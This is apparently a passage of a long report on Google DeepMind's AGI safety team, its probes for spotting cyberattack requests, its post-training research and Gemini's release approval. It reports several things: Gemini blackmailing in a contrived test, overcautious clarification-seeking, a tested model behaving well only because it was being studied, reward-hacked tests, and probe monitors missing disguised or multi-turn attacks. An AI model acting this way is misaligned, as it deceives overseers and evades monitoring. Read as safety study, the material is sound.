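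According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu now worked. Google replied that London remained an important hub, and its spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of DeepMind's leadership would stay there. The two accounts are compatible. Safety researchers in London now had a shorter formal reporting line to Kavukcuoglu, the head of Gemini, but he worked thousands of miles away.

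### The AI Responsibility team goes to global affairs

At the end of August 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was about to move its AI Responsibility team from Google DeepMind to the global affairs division. The team had about 90 people, roughly two to three times as many as ASAT had two years earlier. The move would be part of a wider reorganisation that DIGITIMES dated to early September.

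The AI Responsibility team is separate from ASAT, though headlines that called it Google's "AI safety team" could give the impression that ASAT had left Google DeepMind. The AI Responsibility team's work covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the psychological effects of chatbots. This overlapped with ASAT's work, because ASAT's Frontier Safety staff also developed tests for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 ASAT worked with DeepMind's ethics and responsibility teams on AI assistants and on persuasion, but described them as separate teams.

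It is also unclear whether any of the 90 people came from the Responsible AI teams that moved from Google Research in 2024. The similar names are not enough to show that they did.

The *Journal* had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises team members' objections. They expected to lose independence and to have less access to what Gemini's developers were doing. The reduced access would make it harder to know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but the company refused.

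The refused transfer requests are better evidence of serious concern than the message-board comments. Asking for a transfer takes more effort than complaining, and can annoy a new manager before the job begins. The comments don't show how many of the 90 held these views, and people often object to being reorganised.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. It said that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". The Russian technology site iXBT (2026), relaying a report by Quartz, cites assurances that the team would keep its remit, access to DeepMind, computing power and staff numbers, and would continue to publish outside the company.

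If Google keeps these promises, they answer much of the objection about access. Someone testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon needs the model well before release, enough computing power to run the tests, and developers who will answer questions. A team in another division can have all of these. But developers also discuss plans in meetings and corridors long before there is a model to test, and testers can't use a formal right of access to ask about plans they haven't heard of.

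Google's reasoning in 2024 supports the staff on this point. The company may have since found that scattered responsibility teams were duplicating work. But if being near the developers justified a reorganisation in 2024, losing that closeness two years later must have had some drawback.

The promises protect the team's independence less, because they leave open who sets its priorities and decides on promotions. Inside Google DeepMind, the team already answered to the organisation whose models it was testing, so it wasn't independent there either. But global affairs has to defend Google's record to governments, and a finding that Gemini gives useful help with a weapon would be awkward for it. The division might want to know about such a finding before a regulator does and still have reasons not to publish it. A fair test of the company's assurances would be whether the team continues to publish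 unwelcome results.

### ASAT's position in late 2026

The transfer left ASAT in Google DeepMind, so its reporting line runs up to Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. In 2024 ASAT belonged to Dragan's organisation, but the job advertisement of early 2026 suggests that its work had since become more closely tied to post-training. Pichai and Hassabis named no safety team in their messages of August 2026. It remains unconfirmed whether ASAT still reports to Kavukcuoglu through Dragan's organisation or now does so through a head of post-training.

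Kavukcuoglu was still in charge at the end of November, when the *Financial Times* published an interview with him. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he credited Google's recent progress partly to AI systems that help develop their successors, and said that human oversight would remain essential. He also said that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had added focus to the work. Brin was collaborating with the AI researchers in Mountain View, so Gemini's developers had a powerful ally whose influence didn't depend on the reporting line.

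Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October in protest at agreements that let the Pentagon use Google's models in classified settings. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were inadequate for such uses. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had resigned over the same issue in June. He had campaigned inside the company for months before Google signed the deal, and said senior managers had insisted that it would not sign. According to Nolan, Turner had also tried to win over Dean, who at the time reported directly to Pichai.

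## How the AGI safety team's research reaches Gemini

In August 2024 a reader suggested to Shah that ASAT should spend most of its time on the weaknesses of current models, such as prompts that get around their safety training. Shah disagreed. He thought most of the work needed to make a current product safe had little to do with the problems ASAT was meant to solve, especially misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. He guessed a team working only on current safety practice would make research progress about ten times more slowly.

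Nobody can check that figure, and it came from the person with the most reason to defend the team's agenda, but the argument behind it is reasonable. Much practical safety work consists of getting known techniques to run reliably in a product, which takes a lot of time and teaches researchers little about future systems. Shah still wanted ASAT to do some of it, because experiments on real models reveal problems that nobody would have predicted, and because the team would one day have to put its own research into practice. He also said there was no sharp line between ASAT and Gemini Safety, and limited his argument to the period when models were not yet very capable.

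### Choosing work that Google could use

In a February 2025 advertisement for new posts on Google DeepMind's ASAT, Shah explained how the team chose its projects. Most researchers still picked their own, as DeepMind's Alignment Team had done in 2022. But Shah now favoured projects whose results Google would clearly want to adopt at some point, or that needed something only a laboratory building the most advanced models has, such as enormous computing power, the weights of the best models or confidential knowledge of the latest methods.

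Shah used to think that ASAT should work on whatever seemed most important, because its researchers could do it better than most other groups. One of his examples was grokking, in which a model that has only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Many people had tried to explain it, and he thought ASAT's explanation was the best. But he had come to believe that plenty of important work met his two conditions and that the rest was not much more important. If someone on the team wanted to do a project that met neither, he was now more likely to recommend doing it with outside collaborators. About ten ASAT members were mentoring researchers elsewhere. Over the previous year they had supervised some 50 people, who produced about 25 papers.

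The 2025 rule reduced but did not end the separation between ASAT's agenda and Gemini's. A project could qualify even if Gemini's developers had no use for it yet, as long as the researchers kept eventual adoption in mind. One of Shah's goals was to have ready, by the end of 2025, safeguards that read a model's internal activations and were better than the usual kind, even if only faster or cheaper. ASAT met a version of this goal with probes.

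### The change of course

By July 2026 the team had taken up current Gemini priorities it had once avoided, and Shah and Farquhar gave three reasons. First, they now think today's models probably resemble the future systems that will greatly speed up AI research, so a method that aligns current models has a good chance of working on those systems too. Second, early choices may be hard to reverse. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is mostly in language people can read, but whether it stays that way may depend on how developers train the models in between. Third, progress could be so fast that one of the next few Gemini models does the AI research itself. Google would then need to align that model, and research aimed at a more distant system would come too late.

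The claim that methods will carry over is a reversal for ASAT. It also appears to conflict with what Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025. He said that success in aligning current models was not much evidence about superhuman ones, because he worries about supervising an AI whose arguments people struggle to follow, and current models do not pose that difficulty. The two positions are compatible if the methods only have to work on the next systems, which would be good enough to do AI research but not yet beyond human supervision. Somebody would still have to solve the harder problem later, perhaps with those systems' help. Shah doubts that very fast progress is imminent, so preparing for it is a precaution.

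ASAT created a new area of work called Deep Alignment for the projects it now carries out with Gemini teams. Other parts of ASAT have changed less. Its Amplified Oversight work still focuses mostly on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a less capable judge picks the winner. Another group studies the theory of how agents form beliefs and goals.

The interpretability researchers moved towards practical work mainly because their more ambitious methods had disappointed them. In 2024 they concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's activations down into many separate concepts. According to Shah and Farquhar, the results on practical tasks were mostly negative. Neel Nanda, who leads the group, told 80,000 Hours that he had once hoped to understand nearly everything important happening inside a model and no longer thought this realistic. He had come to favour probes,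 a much older and simpler technique. In one experiment, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, but a probe could still detect from its activations that the requests were harmful.

### How a probe works

Developers can have a second language model read every request and flag the dangerous ones, but this may double the cost of answering if the second model is about as capable as the first. Nanda thinks monitoring Gemini has to be cheap, since doubling the cost of running Gemini would double Google's budget for it. A probe costs very little because it reuses numbers that Gemini has already computed while reading the request.

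In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because an attacker and a company's own security staff often ask nearly the same question. They collected short attack requests that security experts had written or selected, and harmless requests of several kinds. Some harmless requests came from real users, with personal information removed. Others were deliberately confusing, such as a question about how hackers had exploited a software flaw in a famous data breach.

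They ran each request through Gemini and recorded its activations at one layer near the middle of the network, which gave them a long list of numbers for every token. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages over all the tokens:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Here *xⱼ* is the list of numbers for token *j*, *w* is the list of learned weights, and *n* is the number of tokens. Training adjusts *w*, but not Gemini's own weights, until attacks tend to score high and harmless requests low. When the probe is in use, any request that scores above a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard.

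### What failed on long requests

Gemini 2.5 accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, but the researchers wanted to train their probes on short requests because long ones take far more computing power. To test this approach, they hid attack requests among whole code repositories. They also built harmless requests of similar length, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. The simple probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

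The averaging causes this failure. Suppose each token of an attack scores 3 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 20-token attack on its own averages 3. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average is almost exactly −1, the same as for harmless code. A more elaborate design, the attention probe, learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks.

The researchers then tried using only the highest-scoring tokens. This caught nearly all the long attacks, but one version also flagged 82% of the long harmless requests, because something in a million tokens of harmless code is likely to look suspicious by chance. They eventually chose a compromise that takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so a short attack stands out but a single odd token usually doesn't.

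| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless requests flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Overall error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |
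| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short coding requests. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a probe with that rate would flag about 70 harmless requests for every attack. The weighting makes sense for a product with a huge number of users, but it also makes the overall error look better than the probe's record against attackers.

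Kramár and colleagues' probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language models, but in their full results Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than the selected probe. Because the margins of error are wide, their description of their best probes as comparable to Flash is fairer than their claim at one point that the probes are better than language models.

The researchers got the best results by combining the probe with Flash. The probe handles requests with very high or very low scores, and the system passes the uncertain ones to Flash. A combination that used Flash for about 8% of requests had a lower error than either alone, though again the margins of error overlapped. The researchers estimated that a combined system could beat Flash for roughly a fiftieth of its cost. An attention probe they trained directly on long requests did slightly better than the selected probe but cost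 22 times as much to train.

The selected probe was much weaker against attackers trying to evade it. It missed about a quarter of the attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, and more than two-fifths of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Flash missed fewer of both but was not reliable either. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their methods do little to stop an attacker who adapts to the defence. Probes are therefore useful mainly as a first filter that takes little compute.

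### Getting probes into production

The results helped Google deploy probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues thank a Google group called Gemini Introspection, with more than a dozen named members, for adding the probes to those versions. Other colleagues supplied datasets, evaluations and engineering tools. Kramár and colleagues don't describe an approval process or say which of these groups had to agree before the launch. According to Shah and Farquhar, probes are "quite a complex change in production" because they touch many parts of the infrastructure. The people who ran those parts probably had to accept the change, as did those responsible for Gemini's speed and running costs.

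Shah and Farquhar credit the Frontier Safety Framework with getting Google to start on such safeguards well before it needed them. This is plausible, because a change involving so many groups would be hard to make in the weeks before a launch.

The probes are good evidence that ASAT has influenced Gemini, though the company's own staff are the only source for the deployment. Google might have adopted probes without ASAT, since Anthropic researchers had already published work in 2025 on probes that need little compute, and anyone at Google could have read it. But in Google's tests, a design those researchers had proposed for long inputs flagged about 14% of the long harmless requests, compared with 1.2% for ASAT's selected probe. ASAT probably got Google a usable version sooner, and one that flagged fewer harmless requests.

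### Which stage of training makes Gemini safe

A probe watches Gemini from outside and leaves the model as it is. Deep Alignment wants to change the model itself, which requires knowing which stage of training produces the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes an attempt by Nanda's group to find out. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.)

The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, fine-tuned them on the mixture of examples that Google uses for Gemini, and compared them with the finished products. The finished products had also been through the remaining stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, so any difference in behaviour should have come from those stages.

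The tests measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests that only sounded harmful. They also included moral dilemmas and tasks in which doing the right thing meant missing a performance target. In another test, a model had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script it wasn't allowed to edit, and the researchers counted how often it cheated. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised requests from users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models.

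The fine-tuned models and the finished ones scored about the same across the tests, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning combined, and that reinforcement learning adds little. They did not claim that this holds for other companies' models or for future versions of Gemini.

Readers who commented on Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* offered other explanations for the result. One suggested that Google's post-training team might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case the result reflects Google's current methods more than the value of the technique. This reader also thought the tests might miss changes that reinforcement learning does make. Another asked how much of the effect came from pre-training, which can't be determined from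 the comparison because every model in it had been through both pre-training and SFT.

Reinforcement learning may also have an indirect effect. The example responses used in fine-tuning often come from another AI model, called the teacher, whose behaviour developers may have shaped with reinforcement learning. If the model being fine-tuned, called the student, picks up that behaviour from the examples, it counts as an effect of fine-tuning in the comparison.

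The researchers wrote that fine-tuning was a good place to intervene and that they planned to do so, but they did not report any resulting change to Gemini. Their finding about Gemini could lead to influence over the model, whereas the probes were already protecting a product.

### Why the obvious fixes were hard

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (June 2026) describes why deleting the fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted behaviour works surprisingly badly as a way to prevent it. The researchers looked at three traits of Gemini: expressing distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, often questioning whether the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

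To trace these traits, they fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 requests from the training data of Olmo 3, an openly available model. They repeated this with the same requests, changing only which model had written the responses. Blackmail and confusion about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely disappeared with the responses normally used to train Olmo, which came from other companies' models. The expressions of distress hardly depended on which model had written the responses, so they probably have a different cause.

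The researchers then picked out the 734 requests for which a response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only these requests produced the confusion, and using Olmo's for only these removed it. But when the researchers deleted the 734 requests and kept Gemini's responses to the rest, the confusion remained almost unchanged. They found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 requests that involved role-play. Apparently the remaining examples carry enough of the teacher's character to produce the same behavior. A safety team that gave Gemini's developers a list of bad examples to delete would therefore have achieved very little, and it would have to supply better responses as replacements.

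*Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits. They trained it on artificial documents describing Gemini as having those traits, and then on artificial conversations in which it displayed them. Training on the conversations worked well, even in situations quite unlike the training examples, such as a long exchange with a user whose delusions kept escalating.

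Several attempts failed before this. To teach the model not to rush into tasks, the researchers wrote examples in which it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Each example was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Training on the documents often damaged the model's general abilities, and the team worked for many weeks without a good result. Some versions became worse at using software tools because the artificial conversations never included any. This could look like progress on safety, since a model that can no longer use a tool may make up an excuse for not using it, and the test can count that excuse as a principled refusal. Mixing in Gemini's ordinary fine-tuning data prevented much of the damage.

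Gemini's developers worry about these side effects, and the researchers could find and fix many of them because they worked with Gemini's own data and a recent Gemini model.

### The bottleneck

Shah thinks that getting research adopted in Gemini now limits his team more than the research itself. He told Wiblin that ASAT has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do, and that the hard part is building something into Gemini and checking that it does no harm elsewhere. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore needed more people who would do the obvious thing and get it into the product, and fewer who wanted to work out the ideal method and write a paper about it. It had also needed more software engineering. This shift had begun by February 2025, when ASAT planned to hire more engineers than scientists in its first round.

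Shah advises people outside the company to think of Google DeepMind as apathetic. He believes that it does care about safety, but says that it can make only a few safety changes at a time and that everyone is busy. He therefore advises anyone with a proposal to explain exactly what the developers need to do and why it won't damage anything else they care about. ASAT's role is advisory, so it has to persuade people in much the same way. It has one advantage over outsiders, which is that Shah's manager, Dragan, was co-leading Gemini's post-training by December 2025.

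Shah also said that Google can change filters outside the model much more easily than the weights. This may be why ASAT's probes reached users while its work on fine-tuning had not yet produced a reported change. ASAT has also worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into AI agents the company uses internally.

The technical difficulty may not explain everything. Changes meant to make Gemini better at coding or mathematics can also have side effects, but the developers still make them because they have the staff to deal with the problems and a strong reason to do so. Shah is describing a real constraint, but Google could loosen it by spending more, since the number of safety changes it can manage at once depends partly on how much developer time it gives them.

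ASAT's earlier separation probably made the bottleneck worse. While the team avoided Gemini's current priorities, it had less reason to hire engineers who could work on production systems, and its researchers got less practice in dealing with the developers' other requirements. But the team also did several years of research that might not have happened otherwise. If Shah's tenfold estimate was even roughly right, the separation was worthwhile in 2024, when models were too weak for much of the work to be urgent.

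### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Nanda has claimed that good safety work usually advances capabilities too. If he is right, a separate agenda can't prevent safety researchers from helping to make models more powerful, though people might want one partly for that reason.

Shah's view of alignment research gives the claim some support. He expects most of it to involve looking at what is going wrong with current models, predicting what will go wrong with the next few, and fixing it with fairly ordinary machine-learning research. He told 80,000 Hours that this looks "very, very, very similar to capabilities research". But using similar methods doesn't guarantee similar results, so ASAT's own projects are a better test of the claim.

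One of them, which ASAT calls MONA, seems to fit Nanda's claim. Suppose an AI system must write tests and then a program that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for the final result, so it may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. MONA scores the tests as soon as the system writes them, based on how useful an overseer expects them to be, and doesn't change the score in light of what happens later. The system therefore no longer has an incentive to write easy tests, even if the overseer would not have recognised the trick.

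Shah guessed that the overseer's step-by-step judgements would also make current models more capable. When the only reward comes at the end of training on a task, identifying which of many actions earned it is hard, and a score for each step makes this much easier. He said he was speculating and that the researchers had not tested the idea. The method also needs much more human effort, and it would limit a system like AlphaGo, whose best moves looked wrong to human experts.

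The post-training research also supports the claim, because anyone who trains models would like to know which stage shapes a model's behaviour and why deleting bad examples fails. The researchers used one technique to trace both blackmail, a safety problem, and confusion about the date, which mainly annoys users. To deal with the constant requests for clarification, they also built a tool that finds overused patterns in training data, which they say works on any set of conversations or documents.

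The probes are a counterexample. By making monitoring cheaper, they may make it easier for Google to release a powerful model, which is commercially valuable, but they don't make Gemini any better at writing code or answering hard questions. The artificial documents and conversations are also a counterexample, since the researchers had to work hard just to avoid making the model worse.

Safety research sometimes benefits from Google's other AI work in turn. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs for a probe. The search closed about half the gap between an ordinary attention probe and the best performance they thought possible. In another experiment, they used AlphaEvolve to search for prompts that would get past Gemini's safety training. Because they counted a missing answer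 as a success, it sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers.

A few projects can't show how often Nanda's claim holds, but "usually" seems too strong if the claim is that the model itself becomes more capable. The claim is more convincing if it is about knowledge and tools.

A separate agenda therefore does little to stop capability researchers from using safety research, since they can read ASAT's papers regardless of whom the team reports to. It may limit how many safety researchers become experts in Gemini's training process. Mostly, it gives safety researchers time to work on problems that no product team needs solved yet. Debate, for example, is mainly meant to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and Gemini's developers can still manage without it.

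In July 2026 ASAT was still doing that kind of work alongside Deep Alignment. But a team that agrees to help with Gemini's current problems will never run out of them. In 2025 Shah guessed that his own views determined about half of ASAT's priorities, though he admitted making up the number. How much long-term research continues may depend a good deal on whether he and his successors keep reserving people for it.

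## Who decides whether a Gemini model is released

ASAT can offer Gemini's developers a probe or a better fine-tuning method, but they can turn it down. The team also can't block a release. Shah told 80,000 Hours that if Pichai disagrees with the team's recommendation, Pichai's decision stands.

The main check on a release is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), and ASAT did much of the early work on it. Google published the current version, 3.1, in April 2026. The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs). To define a CCL, staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm and determine the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels (TCLs), which cover significant but less than severe harm.

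| Subject | Level | A model reaches the level if it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Critical | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| The same weapons | Tracked | gives such people help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
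| Manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | can change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings so substantially and systematically that it adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical | has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Automating AI research | Critical | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
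| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |

Google measures the harm that misuse adds relative to a world without generative AI, but it gives no figures for "severe" or "substantially", so the people who design the tests have to choose them.

### From testing to approval

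Google checks a model several times during development. After a round of post-training, staff compare the new version's size, origins and general benchmark scores with those of the last version they assessed in full. If the model has improved enough to undermine their earlier reasons for accepting the risk, they assess it in full again. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside Google, although Google can make an exception for a small group of trusted testers. According to Shah and Farquhar, the benchmark measure that ASAT developed with Epoch helps identify which of Google's models most need assessing.

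The full assessment relies mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test for particular dangerous skills. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing power, since people misusing it would do the same. ASAT runs these assessments with many other teams. It developed the tests for stealth and situational awareness, while partner teams developed those for cyberattacks and manipulation.

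Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. According to the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' policies, the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. Google released both models and continued to add safeguards.

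When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff investigate further and draw up a response plan. Usually the plan is to add safeguards, but if they decide that the model is still far from the critical level, they can move the threshold instead. This makes sense if the old threshold was too cautious, but it also means that the company both sets the threshold and decides when to move it.

Many teams build the safeguards, which can include safety training, monitoring and checks on users' identities. ASAT contributes less to this work than to the assessments. Staff then estimate how much risk remains. If a model has reached a critical level, they must also argue, in a safety case that others can check, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

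The estimate can account for what other companies have released. If a rival already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single decision. But if the rival has a similar policy, it can point to Gemini when it releases its next model, so each company's release makes the other's easier to justify.

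As a last step, the "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a model that has reached one of the levels can go to outside users. Google doesn't say who that is. Version 2.0 gave examples, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council inside Google DeepMind. In 2025 Legg led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, co-chaired the second. Version 3.1's new one-paragraph section on governance names nobody. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the update, welcomed the tracked levels and stricter security but called the governance section thin. It also criticised Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

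The formal power to stop a release therefore belongs to an unnamed body, and Pichai can overrule a recommendation from safety staff. ASAT can supply evidence and ask for more time. Shah said that safety staff sometimes insist on more time for their tests, but there is a limit because launch schedules matter so much.

The safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside Google. If a model could help someone build a weapon, Google can keep training it and use it internally without those safeguards, as long as it considers the model's weights secure enough. For risks from AI research and loss of control, Google also requires approval before high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

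### An assessment of Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is about the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026. One assessment covers the two critical levels for AI research. Tests for misuse have to allow for attackers who might work harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help out of a model. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so for these levels it can also use evidence about its own progress.

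A model reaches the first level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The second level requires a model that can do all the work of a research team. Google found that AI was automating some parts of the research but people were still involved. Taken at face value, these findings put Argon below both levels.

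The two findings are compatible because speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose coding takes a third of the time on a research project and a model makes it three times as fast. The project now takes

2/3 + (1/3)/3 = 7/9

of the original time, so the whole process is only about 29% faster. This may also be how to reconcile the report with Kavukcuoglu's remark a month later that AI systems which help develop their successors were partly responsible for Google's recent progress.

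The first level is awkward as a condition for release because a model reaches it only after people have used it to speed up research. Google therefore has to use a model before it can check for this level. Google is also the only source of information on how fast its own research is going.

Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the 217-page report and the much shorter model card in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a post on his blog thezvi. He thought the report's length was a good sign but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. The model card's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds" didn't reassure him. He also noted that Google, in its summary, could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the framework's thresholds.

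Mowshowitz's most important point for the approval process is that Argon recognises much more often than earlier models did that it is being tested. In one passage he quotes, Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. A model that behaves well for this reason may behave differently when it thinks nobody is studying it. He found mixed evidence on how much this affected the results.

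### How a small team's policy came to cover all of Google

The first version of the framework appeared on 17 May 2024, when ASAT had only a few dozen people. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar policies, and governments asked AI companies for them at a summit in Seoul a few days later. Some people at ASAT had spent years thinking about these risks, and probably few others at Google could have written the document. Drafting it did not give them authority over the product teams. Executives had to adopt the policy, and they can change it.

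Shah and Farquhar say the team tries to find approximate measures for vague concepts, so that people without specialist knowledge can make decisions that used to need an expert. A product manager can't easily judge whether a model is becoming dangerous but can see whether its score has passed a threshold. This helps explain how the work spread, since a few dozen people can't attend every launch meeting at Google but can influence the numbers that others bring to those meetings.

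Critics of the 2024 version called it weak and noted that it never used the word "commit". Shah accepted that description but defended the cautious wording because he thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. He told 80,000 Hours that Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, so he trusts its statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Later versions are more definite. In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google wrote that it would add automated monitoring when a model became capable enough at the kind of reasoning needed to undermine human control, but it still wrote only that it "intend[s] to evaluate" its most powerful models. Shah and Farquhar say version 2.0 was the first such policy from any company to have a section on misalignment, and that it made much clearer which safeguards Google expected at each level. In version 3.0 (September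 2025), Google added manipulation to the risks covered. In version 3.1, Google writes that it conducts assessments before a model's first external release and that it will release a model at one of the levels "only after" approval.

Version 3.1, from 2026, also changed the main threshold for misalignment. Version 2.0 had two critical levels for reasoning related to misalignment, while Version 3.1 has a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. This could be a step back, because a tracked level doesn't require a safety case. But Google now says it will periodically repeat the risk assessment for any model that reaches the level, and that the assessment will include high-risk uses inside the company.

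Google can accept weaker security than its framework recommends if it judges the protection adequate, and it says it may change its approach as it learns more. But since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes it riskier for Google to ignore its framework, though the company can still rewrite it.

### Shah's case against a veto

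Wiblin recorded his interview with Shah in December 2025 and released it in 2026. His listeners' most common question was whether ASAT could veto the training or release of a dangerous model. Shah disagreed with the assumptions behind the question.

Shah thinks that people who want a veto are treating the safety team and the company as adversaries, which he considers inaccurate and unhealthy. DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team for years without having to. But a safety team could hold a veto without being hostile to the company, just as an airline captain can refuse to fly an aircraft without being the airline's enemy. Even if the company is merely apathetic, as he suggests, busy managers can easily overlook a warning, and a veto would force them to deal with it.

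Shah sees his job as giving decision-makers the information they need to make the right decision. That is enough if they would otherwise go wrong through ignorance, but it helps less if they understand the risk and have strong reasons to accept it. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% in July 2026 after news that Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*. Pichai could believe everything ASAT told him about a model and still give the risk of releasing it a different weight than ASAT would.

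If Shah thinks something is wrong, he tells Dragan, and if she agrees, she can recommend to the next level up that Google not launch the model. Her post as co-leader of Gemini's post-training gives her recommendation weight, but it also makes her partly responsible for finishing the model. She also has a public role in defending it, since she and Raluca Ada Popa wrote Google's announcement about Argon's safeguards (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). As Shah describes the process, a concern goes no further unless it persuades Dragan. After her, it now has to go through Kavukcuoglu.

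Shah also distrusts rules that a company writes in advance. Some researchers used to want more material about AI alignment in pre-training data, so that models could help with alignment research. Many now want to remove it, partly because a misaligned model could learn how developers plan to catch misaligned models. A company that had promised to include the material would have promised the wrong thing. He adds that companies drop such promises anyway, citing Anthropic's safety policy as an example.

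This is a good argument against detailed promises but not against a veto, because whoever holds a veto can look at the evidence at the time before deciding. Shah prefers that kind of informed judgement to rules. A better objection is that the chief executive who granted the veto could take it away, so it would be only as reliable as that person.

He also thinks that a last-minute block should rarely be necessary, because AI progress is fairly continuous and the thresholds include a margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some test, the alert threshold is 70, and scores never rise by more than 10 points between assessments. If the last model scored 65, the next can't score above 75, so Google can release it without waiting for new results. Requiring tests just before every launch would also encourage staff to design quick ones.

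The margin is useful only while those assumptions hold. Shah believes progress could become much faster if AI takes over AI research, though he expects it to stay gradual relative to the labour and computing power that go into it. He also grants that small changes in post-training can sharply change a model's tendency to misbehave, so he supports testing behaviour before release. Google already runs such tests for harms such as inciting violence or helping to write suicide notes, and he said "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model". The company therefore accepts hard stops for some present-day harms, and it is difficult to see why they would be unhealthy only for catastrophic ones.

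Shah would like outside experts to hold companies to account, and agreed with Wiblin that the way central banks supervise commercial banks is close to what he wants. Inspectors would have detailed access and would not share the biases of company staff. He isn't sure this is politically possible at present. Without it, only senior management or a government can stop a release. His argument against a veto is convincing for ordinary work, where a team that kept threatening to block launches would soon lose people's cooperation. It is much weaker for the rare case in which executives know the facts and want to go ahead anyway, which is the main reason people want a veto.

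### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

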